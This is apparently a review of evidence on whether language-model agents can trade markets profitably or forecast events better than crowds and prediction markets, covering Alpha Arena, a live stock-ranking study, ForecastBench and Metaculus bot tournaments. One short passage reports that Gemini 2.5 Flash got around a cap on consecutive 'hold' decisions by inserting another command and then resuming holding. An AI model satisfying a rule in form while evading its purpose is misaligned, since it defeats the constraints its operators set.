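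The agent also held more cash than it had to. When Wang required at least 30% cash at all times, the agent's share in stocks fell by 36.7 percentage points, although even a fully invested agent would have needed to cut only 30. This is good evidence that a short instruction reliably changes how much risk the agent takes. It is weaker evidence that the agent follows the instruction exactly, because Wang reports average holdings and not how often the agent broke the rule. The harness also supplied the market label, so the agent did not have to judge market conditions itself.

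### How far the results apply

The main study is a preprint by a single author, Wang, who also built the benchmark. Wang has published the code, the market data and the models' replies, so others can recalculate the scores. They cannot inspect every prompt in full because the headlines' licence forbids redistribution.

It is also hard to find an edge in the 56 stocks because many investors follow them closely. Smaller companies' stock prices react more slowly to news, so agents might do better trading those, though trading costs would be higher. Weekly decisions rule out strategies that depend on speed. The ban on short selling seems to matter less. When Wang let three models sell short in a separate trial, their returns rose by 9.0 points in 2022 and fell by 14.4 in 2020, and alpha stayed negative in all but one setting.

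All six models were small or mid-size, so stronger models might do better. Barton and colleagues provide some evidence against a large difference. They gave 416 recorded cryptocurrency trading decisions to three models, including Claude Fable 5, and measured how far each choice fell short of the best one available. The average shortfall was 263 to 264 basis points for all three models, and their choices ranked no better than chance. Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61 for the whole test, compared with $8.25 for Qwen3.7-plus, another of the models. But the decisions covered only seven days, and each model had to work from a fixed record of the situation, so the test does not show what a stronger model could find by running its own analysis of the data.

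## Agents that trade in live markets

In a live test, the agent decides before anyone knows the next price, so the model's training data cannot contain the outcome and the harness cannot reveal it by mistake. The tester therefore does not have to hide names or search for leaks. If the orders are real, the agent also pays actual fees and trades at prices that other traders accept.

Luck and market exposure can still affect the results of a live test. An agent that holds technology stocks while they rise makes money just as it would in a backtest. The test period also can't be rerun. Wang could replay 2022 six times with the same model and hide the news in some runs to see whether it mattered, but a live tester must run every variant and extra copy in parallel from the start.

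The public contests have mostly ended in losses after two or three weeks, too short a time to measure an edge. One longer study, in which a model ranked about 1,000 US stocks every day, reports a large gain. Much of that gain could come from market exposure and a few large technology companies.

### The first season of Alpha Arena

The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade with real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which ran from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Six models received $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies without human intervention. A perpetual future is a contract with no expiry date that follows the price of a coin. Traders can use it to bet on a rise or a fall, and can use leverage to take positions worth many times the money they put down.

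Every two to three minutes, the harness sent each model recent prices and volumes, indicators such as moving averages and the relative strength index, its current positions and its return so far. The models received no news, had no tools for calculations and could not look up their earlier decisions. The season therefore tested whether a model could trade by reading familiar indicators. The models had no way to analyse a long price history for new signals.

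For each new position, a model chose the size and leverage, stated its confidence, and set prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. On October 19, when its account was worth $10,259, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, a position of about $67,000. It held the position through 443 consecutive prompts over almost 16 hours, until bitcoin reached the model's target of $111,000. The 2.8% rise earned about $1,840, or 18% of the account. If bitcoin had instead fallen 1.5% to the model's stop price, the trade would have lost about 10% of the account. Although a model received nearly 10,000 prompts during the season, a few positions of this size could decide its result.

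Two models made money. The next table compares the returns in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) with the returns implied by the closing balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Those balances came from Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

| Model | Return, Sina | Return, ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
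| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |

The two sources disagree about the size of the losses and about whether Grok or Gemini lost more. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, matching Sina's figure. By either source's figures, the six accounts together lost 28% to 30% of their money.

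The ranking would have been very different a week earlier. *Zero alpha* (2025), a blog post, reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their starting capital by October 27. It compares the models with simulated accounts that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. About 10% of the random accounts did as well as the best model had done by then. But six models were competing, and the chance that at least one of six independent random accounts would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The market then turned, and Qwen lost most of its gain. At the end of the season, none of the six results stood out from the random ones.

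Sina also points out that the season had no benchmark of holding bitcoin. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of each result came from the model's trades and how much from the market's direction.

### Fees and prompt wording

In early trial runs, trading costs affected the models' results more than anything else, because fees erased the small, quick gains the models took. In response, Nof1 rewrote the prompt to require an exit plan for every trade, encourage fewer and larger positions, introduce leverage, and tie position size to the model's stated confidence.

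The last change assumes that a model's confidence indicates how good a trade is, but in Nof1's results, reported confidence seemed unrelated to how well the models traded. Qwen regularly reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest. A rule like this leads an overconfident model to stake too much, as in the football bets.

Even with the new prompt, the models traded at very different rates. Sina reports 43 trades for Qwen over the season and 238 for Gemini. If each trade opened and closed a position as large as the starting account, at a fee of 0.05% each time, 43 trades would cost about 4% of the starting money and 238 would cost about 24%. Leverage increases this cost because the exchange charges the fee on the whole position, not just the money the trader put down. Fees therefore probably contributed a lot to Gemini's loss, though it also misjudged the direction of prices.

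Small changes in wording affected what the models did. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest and stated the order, but several models still read them from oldest to newest, so they mistook rising prices for falling ones. When a prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, some models hesitated or made wrong assumptions. Nof1 corrected both problems before the season began. A different prompt might still have changed the ranking, and Nof1 also saw the ranking change between trial runs.

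Some models had trouble following their own plans. A small version of Qwen 3 bought at $4,463.70 and planned to sell at a 0.5% gain, but wrote down a price only 0.3% higher. It later noticed the error, hesitated and kept the position. In another trial, Nof1 allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. The model issued a different permitted command after the third hold and then went back to holding, which satisfied the rule without changing its behaviour.

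Other habits were stable across the trial runs. Claude rarely bet on a fall in prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. Sina notes that the contest cannot show whether such preferences come from the model or from the risk rules in the prompt. Either way, a model that favors one direction makes money when the market moves that way, whether or not it can predict anything.

### The US stock contests

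In the next round, from November 20 to early December 2025, eight models traded tokens that track the prices of six US technology stocks (Tesla, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Palantir) and the Nasdaq 100 index. These tokens differ from ordinary shares in how they settle and how easily they can be traded. Each model received $10,000 in each of four parallel contests, for a total of $320,000 across all eight models.

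The baseline contest gave the models news and a memory of earlier decisions, according to ForkLog, removing two limits of the first season. A second contest emphasised protecting capital, a third let the models see their rivals' results and rankings, and a fourth encouraged high leverage. All four ran at the same time, so a model's results under different instructions can be compared under the same market conditions.

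Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their capital, as Business Standard reports. Grok 4.20 had the best result, with 158 trades in the contest with visible rivals. Qwen placed 1,418 trades under the same prompt, or about 100 a day.

Grok gained 34.6% in that contest and 12.1% across all four, according to Sina. Since it started each contest with the same amount, it must have averaged about 4.6% in the other three. That is still better than most of its rivals did, but the 34.6% is the highest of 32 short, volatile results, so it overstates Grok's expected return.

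Qwen's record shows that a first-season ranking is a poor guide to the next round. Qwen won the cryptocurrency season with one of the lowest trade counts, but in the two-week round that followed it traded about nine times as often as Grok. The assets, the prompt and the market all differed between the two rounds, so the change can't be clearly attributed to any one of them.

### Why 32 simultaneous results are not 32 tests

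All 32 accounts traded the same seven assets over the same two weeks. If technology stocks fell sharply one day, every account that held them lost money, so treating each loss as separate evidence would count the same fall many times. The results also come from only eight models, each of which entered all four contests.

The effect on the average is easy to calculate if every result has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ results then has the variance

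$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

Independent results would give $\sigma^2/n$. The correlated results are therefore worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

| Correlation between results | Independent results that 32 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |

Adding more models would barely help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$ as $n$ grows. At a correlation of 0.3, even 1,000 accounts would provide only about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones, so more evidence has to come from other weeks.

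If each of 32 independent accounts has an even chance of making a profit, the probability that six or fewer do so is about 0.03%, so that result would be strong evidence that the models trade badly. If returns are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3 between accounts, the probability is about 12%, and an unlucky fortnight could explain the result. The true correlation is unknown, and it may be lower than 0.3 for some pairs because accounts that bet on opposite moves partly offset each other.

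A trader without skill also has a less than even chance of making a profit, because fees push the typical result below zero. The losses are therefore consistent with models that traded a lot and predicted prices no better or worse than chance.

Shared weeks matter less when comparing two models. The market's movement affects both accounts and partly cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, so the variance of the difference, $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, falls as the correlation $\rho$ rises. But because each model has only one account in each contest, the comparison still includes chance differences between runs of the same model, which Wang found to be as large as the gaps between models.

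### Later rounds and other contests

Alpha Arena has no published results from newer models. Sina reported that the second season had not started by late November 2026. Nof1 planned to include models it had developed itself, with web search, longer reasoning and several steps per decision. It also intends to run the season for longer and to add simple trading strategies for comparison. These changes would address several weaknesses of the earlier rounds.

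Azhang concludes in Business Standard that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated harness and data platform. He thinks they are good at research but bad at weighing the many things that move a stock. His view fits the results, but Nof1 plans to offer a system for people to build their own trading agents, so the company stands to benefit if people believe the harness matters.

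Models have lost money in other contests too. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 arenas in which models trade or make market decisions. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. One profitable model per arena is weak evidence of skill, because if eight independent models each have a 20% chance of a profit, the chance that at least one makes a profit is 83%.

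The median is more informative because one lucky account cannot change it much. If the 11 arenas were independent and each median had an even chance of being positive, two or fewer positive medians would occur about 3% of the time. But the arenas may not be independent, because several may have covered the same months and used the same models. A positive return is also a lower standard than beating the market, and a loss can come from fees alone. The count is good evidence that the typical model in these contests did not earn money, and weaker evidence about what a well-equipped agent could do. Moran considers most of the contests too short and noisy for firm conclusions. He expects the same agents would do better inside a leading hedge fund, with its research and faster execution.

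Public contests may also miss successful agents, so the lack of a public winner doesn't rule out a private one. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge, but that people would keep a working strategy to themselves. Such secrecy is plausible because publicity attracts competitors.

Two academic benchmarks from late 2025 are more systematic. LiveTradeBench had 21 language models manage portfolios of US stocks and of prediction-market contracts for 50 days. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, which tests several agent designs with several models in more than one market. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, which Alpha Arena cannot do because all its models share one harness. Both benchmarks still have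 short records, and over 50 trading days the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 2.2.

### A daily ranking of about 1,000 stocks

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) reports the strongest positive result from a live test. From April 2025 to January 2026, Chen and Pu asked a leading US language model, which they do not name, to rate every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. They always used the latest version of the model.

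Chen and Pu used the model through its public web interface. It searched the internet itself, and they supplied no news or accounts. For each stock, they asked it for recent events, price and earnings forecasts, and a score from −5 to +5 for how attractive the stock would be over periods from one day to one year. They collected the scores after the market closed and before it reopened, including almost 156,000 for the one-day period.

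The trades then followed a fixed rule, which was to buy the 20 highest-scoring stocks at the opening auction, weight them by market value, and hold them until the next day's opening auction. Unlike the models in Alpha Arena, this one had no control over position sizes, leverage or the timing of trades. The study therefore tests the model's judgement of stocks and removes most of the ways the Alpha Arena models lost money.

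The portfolio gained about 50%, while the index gained about 26%. Chen and Pu regressed the portfolio's returns on the six standard factors that Huang and Fan also used, and report an alpha of 0.184% a day (t = 2.46), or about 46% a year. They also report an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.43.

The study's tables give larger figures for the same portfolio, with an alpha of 0.334% a day (t = 2.96) and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23. The smaller figures fit the portfolio's reported total return of 50% better, because the average return above the risk-free rate in the tables, 0.370% a day, would compound to roughly 75% over the 158 days in the regression.

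Trading costs are unlikely to explain the gain. On an average day, the rule replaced 57% of the stocks, and the gap between their buying and selling prices averaged 1.63 basis points, so trading would cost about 1 basis point a day. Even at 5 basis points for each purchase and each sale, the daily cost would be about 6 basis points, a third of the smaller alpha. The rule also bought at the first price available after the model gave its scores, so it avoided the timing error that inflates many backtests.

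### Winners, losers and the number of portfolios

The gain came only from the highest-ranked stocks. Across the whole index, the score had almost no correlation with the next day's return. The 20 lowest-ranked stocks had an alpha of −0.129% a day (t = −1.02), which is not significantly different from zero. Chen and Pu conclude that the model can identify winners but not losers.

Chen and Pu suggest that good news is easier for a model to interpret than bad news. Strong earnings or a large contract produces similar reports everywhere. When a company is in trouble, its managers emphasise whatever is going well, and some investors on social media urge others to buy while the price is low. A model that combines these sources may misjudge how bad the news is. Chen and Pu do not test this hypothesis.

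A simpler possible explanation is that the model is as good at finding losers as at finding winners, but nine months of data is too little to show it reliably. The 95% interval for the alpha of the lowest-ranked stocks runs from about −0.38% to +0.12% a day, which includes the −0.184% that equal skill would imply. An appendix to the study describes these stocks as clear underperformers because their portfolio ended the period near its starting value while the index rose. The portfolio's exposures to falling stocks and to value stocks could account for part of that gap.

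Chen and Pu examined more than 200 portfolios. They varied the number of stocks between 10 and 100, used scores for four periods, looked at both ends of the ranking, and divided the index into 50 groups for each period. The headline portfolio of 20 stocks has the highest t-statistic of the four sizes they report for the one-day score, in both the text and the tables.

This selection probably inflates the headline result only a little, since the portfolios of 10, 50 and 100 stocks all had positive alphas with t-statistics of at least 2.0. The scores for different periods are also highly correlated, at 0.97 between the one-day and one-week scores. But the evidence was not strong even before accounting for selection. A t-statistic of 2.46 corresponds to a p-value of 0.014, which a Bonferroni correction for just the four periods raises to 0.056. Both versions of the headline result also fall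 short of the t-statistic of 3.0 that Harvey, Liu and Zhu propose as a threshold for new factors.

### Market exposure and technology stocks

The portfolio often held the same few companies. Broadcom was among the 20 stocks on 63% of days, Nvidia on 61%, Microsoft on 54% and Meta on 44%. Because the rule weights stocks by market value, a company worth $4 trillion counts a hundred times as much as one worth $40 billion. A few large technology companies therefore determined the return on most days, in a period when AI-linked shares rose strongly.

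The six factors only partly correct for this. One measures the difference in returns between value and growth stocks, and the regression shows that the portfolio leaned heavily toward growth. But none measures the return of technology or semiconductor companies. If those companies did better than other growth stocks, the extra return would count as alpha.

The estimated market exposure is also suspiciously low, at about 0.3. Even the portfolio of the 100 highest-ranked stocks had an exposure of only 0.43 in a regression on the market alone, although such a broad group of large companies would normally have an exposure close to 1. A likely cause is that standard daily factors measure returns from one close to the next, while the portfolio's returns run from one opening to the next. If the market jumps on Monday night, the jump appears in Tuesday's factor returns, but in the portfolio's return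 for the period that began on Monday morning. A regression that pairs the two by date would underestimate the exposure and leave part of the market's gain in the alpha.

The effect could be large. The study's regressions imply that the market earned about 0.15% a day above the risk-free rate. If the portfolio's true market exposure was 1 and its other exposures stayed the same, the correction would lower the alpha by about 0.10 percentage points a day. That is more than half of the 0.184% alpha in the text and just under a third of the 0.334% in the tables.

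A direct comparison with the index avoids the problem. The portfolio gained 50% and the index 26%, an average lead of about 0.1 percentage points a day. For that lead to be two standard errors above zero after 158 days, the difference in daily returns would need a standard deviation of no more than about 0.6 points, or 10% a year. The difference may well vary more than that for a portfolio dominated by a few technology giants.

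Wang's method of replacing each purchase with a random stock from the same sector would show whether the model chose well within technology. Another useful test would be to buy the 20 stocks it rated highest in the first month and hold them to the end. If that portfolio gained as much as the model's, the later daily ratings added nothing.

Because the trading was live, memory of later prices can't explain the return, which makes it better evidence than the same return in a backtest. But the test covers only nine months in which the market rose, and nobody can rerun it with another model. Chen and Pu write that they continuously add results to a public repository. Results from months when technology stocks fall would be the most informative, because exposure to those stocks would then lower the portfolio's return while skill would raise it.

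### Explaining returns at earnings announcements

Koijen and Levy's real-time benchmark, described earlier, also prevents the use of later information, but it tests how well a system explains the returns around earnings announcements. The score is the share of the variation in those returns that the system accounts for,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\hat r_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2},$$

where $r_i$ is the return around announcement $i$, $\hat r_i$ is the system's estimate and $\bar r$ is the average return.

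The best systems score close to 20% and standard methods score 8%, which correspond to correlations of about 0.45 and 0.28. The benchmark's correlations can be this high because the information and the price movement arrive at the same time. A signal that had a correlation of 0.45 with future returns, by contrast, would be extremely profitable.

Suppose a company's shares rise 6% within minutes of its earnings announcement, and a system that reads the announcement estimates a gain of 5%. That estimate accounts for most of the move, but to earn the 5%, the system would have had to buy before the company released the announcement.

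Optimizing their instructions improved the systems. LeCompte, who reviews investment research, explains that this meant experimenting with prompts, such as telling the model to judge earnings relative to expectations. That is sensible because the price before the announcement already includes what investors expect. A 20% increase in profit is bad news if they expected 30%. Koijen and Levy also report that their method produces rules that people can read, describing the economic reasons for price movements. Producing these rules is closer to discovering a pattern than anything in Alpha Arena, where the models only chose positions, but the rules describe how investors respond to news that everyone has just received.

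Such a system could still help a trader if prices respond too slowly to news. If it estimates that the news is worth 5% and the shares have risen only 2% after a few minutes, its estimate implies a further rise of about 3 percentage points. A researcher would test such predictions by comparing them with the returns that follow, after trading costs. A high $R^2$ on the benchmark does not show that these predictions are accurate, because when the system and the market disagree, the market may be right and the system wrong.

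Intelligent Alpha, a firm that runs a fund driven by language models, has ten models predict earnings from company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts and up to ten web searches. Business Standard reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025, the best result so far. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a forecaster would be right by always choosing the more common direction. Even an accurate earnings forecast makes money only if it differs from the forecast already reflected in the share price.

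## Agents that forecast events against crowds and prediction markets

In forecasting, an exploitable pattern is a predictable error in a crowd's or market's probability. If events priced at 20% happen only 15% of the time, a forecaster who knows this can improve on the price by forecasting 15%. Such errors seem to be the exception. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

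Matching good human forecasters, adding information to the market price, and earning money after fees are separate achievements. An agent that copies an accurate price can match most people without adding information, and one that improves on the price by one percentage point may lose the gain to fees. By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best people. The evidence that they improve on market prices is much weaker, and the largest profits their developers report are hard to verify.

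### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that uses only questions about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot remember the answers. Each round has 250 "dataset" questions and 250 "market" questions. Templates generate the dataset questions from numerical series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. A question might ask whether a share price will be higher on a certain date than it is now. The market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. For each market question, forecasters receive the market's or crowd's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due.

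ForecastBench's human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, who answered once, in July 2024. The comparison used the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, along with 521 dataset questions. The AI systems answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts every score for question difficulty.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A test with few questions can miss a real gap, so high p-values do not prove equality. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster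 range* reported that the superforecasters still ranked first overall early that month.

Of these tests, dataset questions come closest to finding patterns in raw data. AI systems matched the superforecasters on them in May 2026, and by July the superforecasters ranked below 17 submissions on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only these questions. But a person has to look up each series and work out how often it rises, which software can do in seconds, so a comparison with a simple statistical model would better measure the language model's contribution. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which several forecasters built on language models were at least as accurate with the language model removed.

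Cassi AI's system was the first identified AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On August 11, it scored 76.6 on the leaderboard's Brier Index, and the superforecasters scored 75.6. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100.

Index values from different dates are not comparable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported an April index of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the nearest AI. The superforecasters' index later fell by almost five points, although their forecasts had not changed, because newer questions raised the average difficulty used to calculate it.

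Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, also collected superforecasters' objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One is that each statistical adjustment between the 2024 questions and the current ones adds uncertainty. Only new human forecasts on current questions would answer this objection, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect them in autumn 2026. Another is that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. This applies to Cassi AI's first place on market questions but is less convincing against the overall result, because systems from three organisations came close at the same time.

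### Bots and professional forecasters on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots and people on the same questions. It employs ten "Pros", chosen for their records on the platform, and hides their forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions between January and April, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared ones could not affect the selection, and then combined their forecasts.

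The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of −1.25 means the bot team's probability was about 1.2% lower than the Pro team's, in relative terms.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
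| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. The summer average was closer to zero than the spring one, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence that the teams are equal. In spring, the scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. At that spread, a true gap of 1.25 points would need about 840 questions to reach a t-statistic of 2.

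The near-tie in spring also depended on a minority of questions. The Pros scored better on 64% of the questions overall, which would happen less than 1% of the time if both teams were equally likely to win each one. But the bots won by larger margins when they won. The bots may have had a small timing advantage, because they answered in the last 90 minutes of the Pros' three-day window, when more news was available.

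Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. One possible reason the teams were closer is that the Pros could read each other's forecasts and comments. This would make their errors more alike, so combining their forecasts would remove less error than combining those of separate bots.

Another Metaculus contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, is open to hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth. If AIs made up a tenth of the field and were no better than the other entrants, they would take three or more of the top five places less than 1% of the time. The result is good evidence that the AIs were better than the average entrant, but the ranking does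 not give the margins between entrants, so it cannot show that the winner was better than the best people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

### How a forecasting agent works

A forecasting agent usually starts by searching for news and data about the question. It then estimates a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and adjusts it for the current case. It may repeat the whole forecast several times and combine the answers. The last step, calibration, corrects consistent errors in the forecasts. For example, if events the agent gave a 90% chance have happened only 80% of the time, the software running the agent can change future forecasts of 90% to 80%.

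Metaculus runs a simple forecasting bot with many different language models. The bot searches the internet, runs five times on a prompt of about 30 lines, and submits a combined forecast. The prompt includes instructions to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "yes" and "no", and to give extra weight to the status quo.

Commercial systems add more steps. Cassi AI's system splits a question into smaller ones, filters the search results for relevance and date, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an agent from the company FutureSearch estimated the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. After two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave an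 answer of 7%.

The spring tournament provides some evidence on how much each part helps:

- **Search.** Eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. The two best averaged 3.47 and 3.23 points per question against the other Metaculus bots, with intervals several points wide. The second, which used the news service AskNews, scored higher than a bot with no search, but their intervals overlapped. The trial therefore does not establish how much searching helps. Overlapping intervals are a cautious standard, though, and comparing the two bots question by question might show a clearer difference.
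- **Reasoning.** In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort, the one with more effort scored higher. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with high effort and 4.6 without. The chance of eight wins out of eight between equal bots is 0.4%, although all the pairs answered the same questions, which makes this figure too low.
- **Aggregation.** The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

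Combining repeated answers helps because it averages out random errors. If a model's answers to one question have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this scatter adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score of a single answer but only 0.002 to that of an average of five. Averaging does not remove errors that all five answers share, such as those caused by relying on the same mistaken news report. None of these trials varied the base-rate or calibration step on its own, so they do not show how much either contributes.

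It is also unclear how much of a bot's success comes from its harness. Metaculus's best simple bot placed 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus sees the falling rank as a sign that harnesses keep improving, but the last two ranks both put the bot about 10% of the way down the field. The *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covered 39 developers after the autumn tournament, concluded that the harness matters much more once everyone uses a leading model. In the spring survey, however, using GPT-5.4 was the strongest sign of a good bot, though the link was not statistically significant. Both surveys show only associations, and skilled developers may both choose better models and build better harnesses.

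### Whether forecasters improve on the market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, systems and superforecasters both receive a market price, so matching superforecasters does not show that a system found errors in that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, compared 527 entries with the market as of August 11, 2026. Each entry had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate.

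This comparison uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price the forecasters were shown. That makes the test harder than the one Dominus describes, which is a comparison with the older price. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. A fairer baseline is the score an entry would have received for submitting the older price. That would have been an index of 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher.

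Two forecasters came close to convincingly beating the newer market price. Cassi AI's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (0.002 to 0.035, p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results need no correction for multiple tests because other people had named both forecasters before the analysis. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. But the Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi AI in July because it already ranked high on the leaderboard, so its August result is not a fresh test.

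Cassi AI's lead may also be too large to last. Even a forecaster that knew every true probability could gain 0.022 only if market prices were typically wrong by about 15 percentage points. That is a large error for a question pool in which half the prices are within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Some of these prices come from Manifold, where people bet with play money, and Metaculus, where they do not bet, so even a real improvement on them would not necessarily earn money.

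ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. These models lack the tools of the tournament entries. Across 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts in 30 runs, providing the price raised the index by a median of 15.7 points per run. The median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying the price. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the price. This may not be true of agents that can search, since they can find other evidence, though they can also look up the current price.

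A model that follows the market price cannot correct that price when it is wrong. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* illustrates this with forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts when the central bank gave no signal, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves.

### The blending test

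The accuracy of a model on its own does not show whether it adds information to the price. A tester can find out by blending the two. Let $m$ be the market price and $q$ the model's probability. The blend is

$$b = m + w(q-m),$$

where $w$ is the weight on the model. A weight of 0 reproduces the market, and a weight of 1 reproduces the model. Using only earlier questions, the tester chooses the weight with the lowest Brier score, which is

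$$w = \frac{\sum_i (q_i-m_i)(y_i-m_i)}{\sum_i (q_i-m_i)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if event $i$ happened and 0 if it did not. The numerator is positive if events tend to happen more often than the price implies when the model's probability is above the price. The tester then fixes the weight and compares the blend with the market price on later questions. If the model only copies the price and adds noise, the weight will be close to zero and the blend will do no better than the market.

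The market price must be from the same time as the forecast. If the price were ten days old, a model that had read newer news would seem to add information the market already has.

A model can add information even if it is less accurate than the market. Suppose the market's probabilities typically miss the true ones by 5 percentage points and the model's miss by 10, with independent errors. The model's expected Brier score is 0.0075 worse than the market's, but a blend of the two that gives the model its best weight, 0.2, scores 0.0005 better than the market. A leaderboard would show only that the model scored worse than the market. *Beyond Brier* notes that subtracting the market's score from every forecaster's score on the same questions does not change their ranking, because every score changes by the same amount.

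*Beyond Brier*, a company's preprint from June 2026, comes closest to a blending test on ForecastBench. It found that models added almost nothing to the market price over 25 rounds. But small contributions are hard to detect. In the example above, with true probabilities near 50%, the blend's advantage would need about 8,000 independent questions to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

### How many questions a test needs

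Even a large edge takes hundreds of questions to establish. In the earlier example, with a price of 0.60 and a model that correctly says 0.70, the model's expected Brier score is 0.01 better than the market's. On a single question, it is 0.07 better if the event happens and 0.13 worse if it does not, which gives the gain a standard deviation of about 0.092. The standard error of the average over $n$ questions is 0.092/√$n$. For an expected t-statistic of 2, the tester needs

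$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.092}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 340$$

independent questions. An 80% chance of reaching that threshold takes about 660 questions.

The number rises quickly as the edge shrinks, because halving the edge cuts the expected gain to a quarter but only halves the noise. The next table keeps the price at 0.60 and assumes the model always gives the true probability.

| True chance | Expected Brier gain | Questions needed |
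|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.0100 | 340 |
| 65% | 0.0025 | 1,460 |
| 62% | 0.0004 | 9,400 |
| 61% | 0.0001 | 38,000 |

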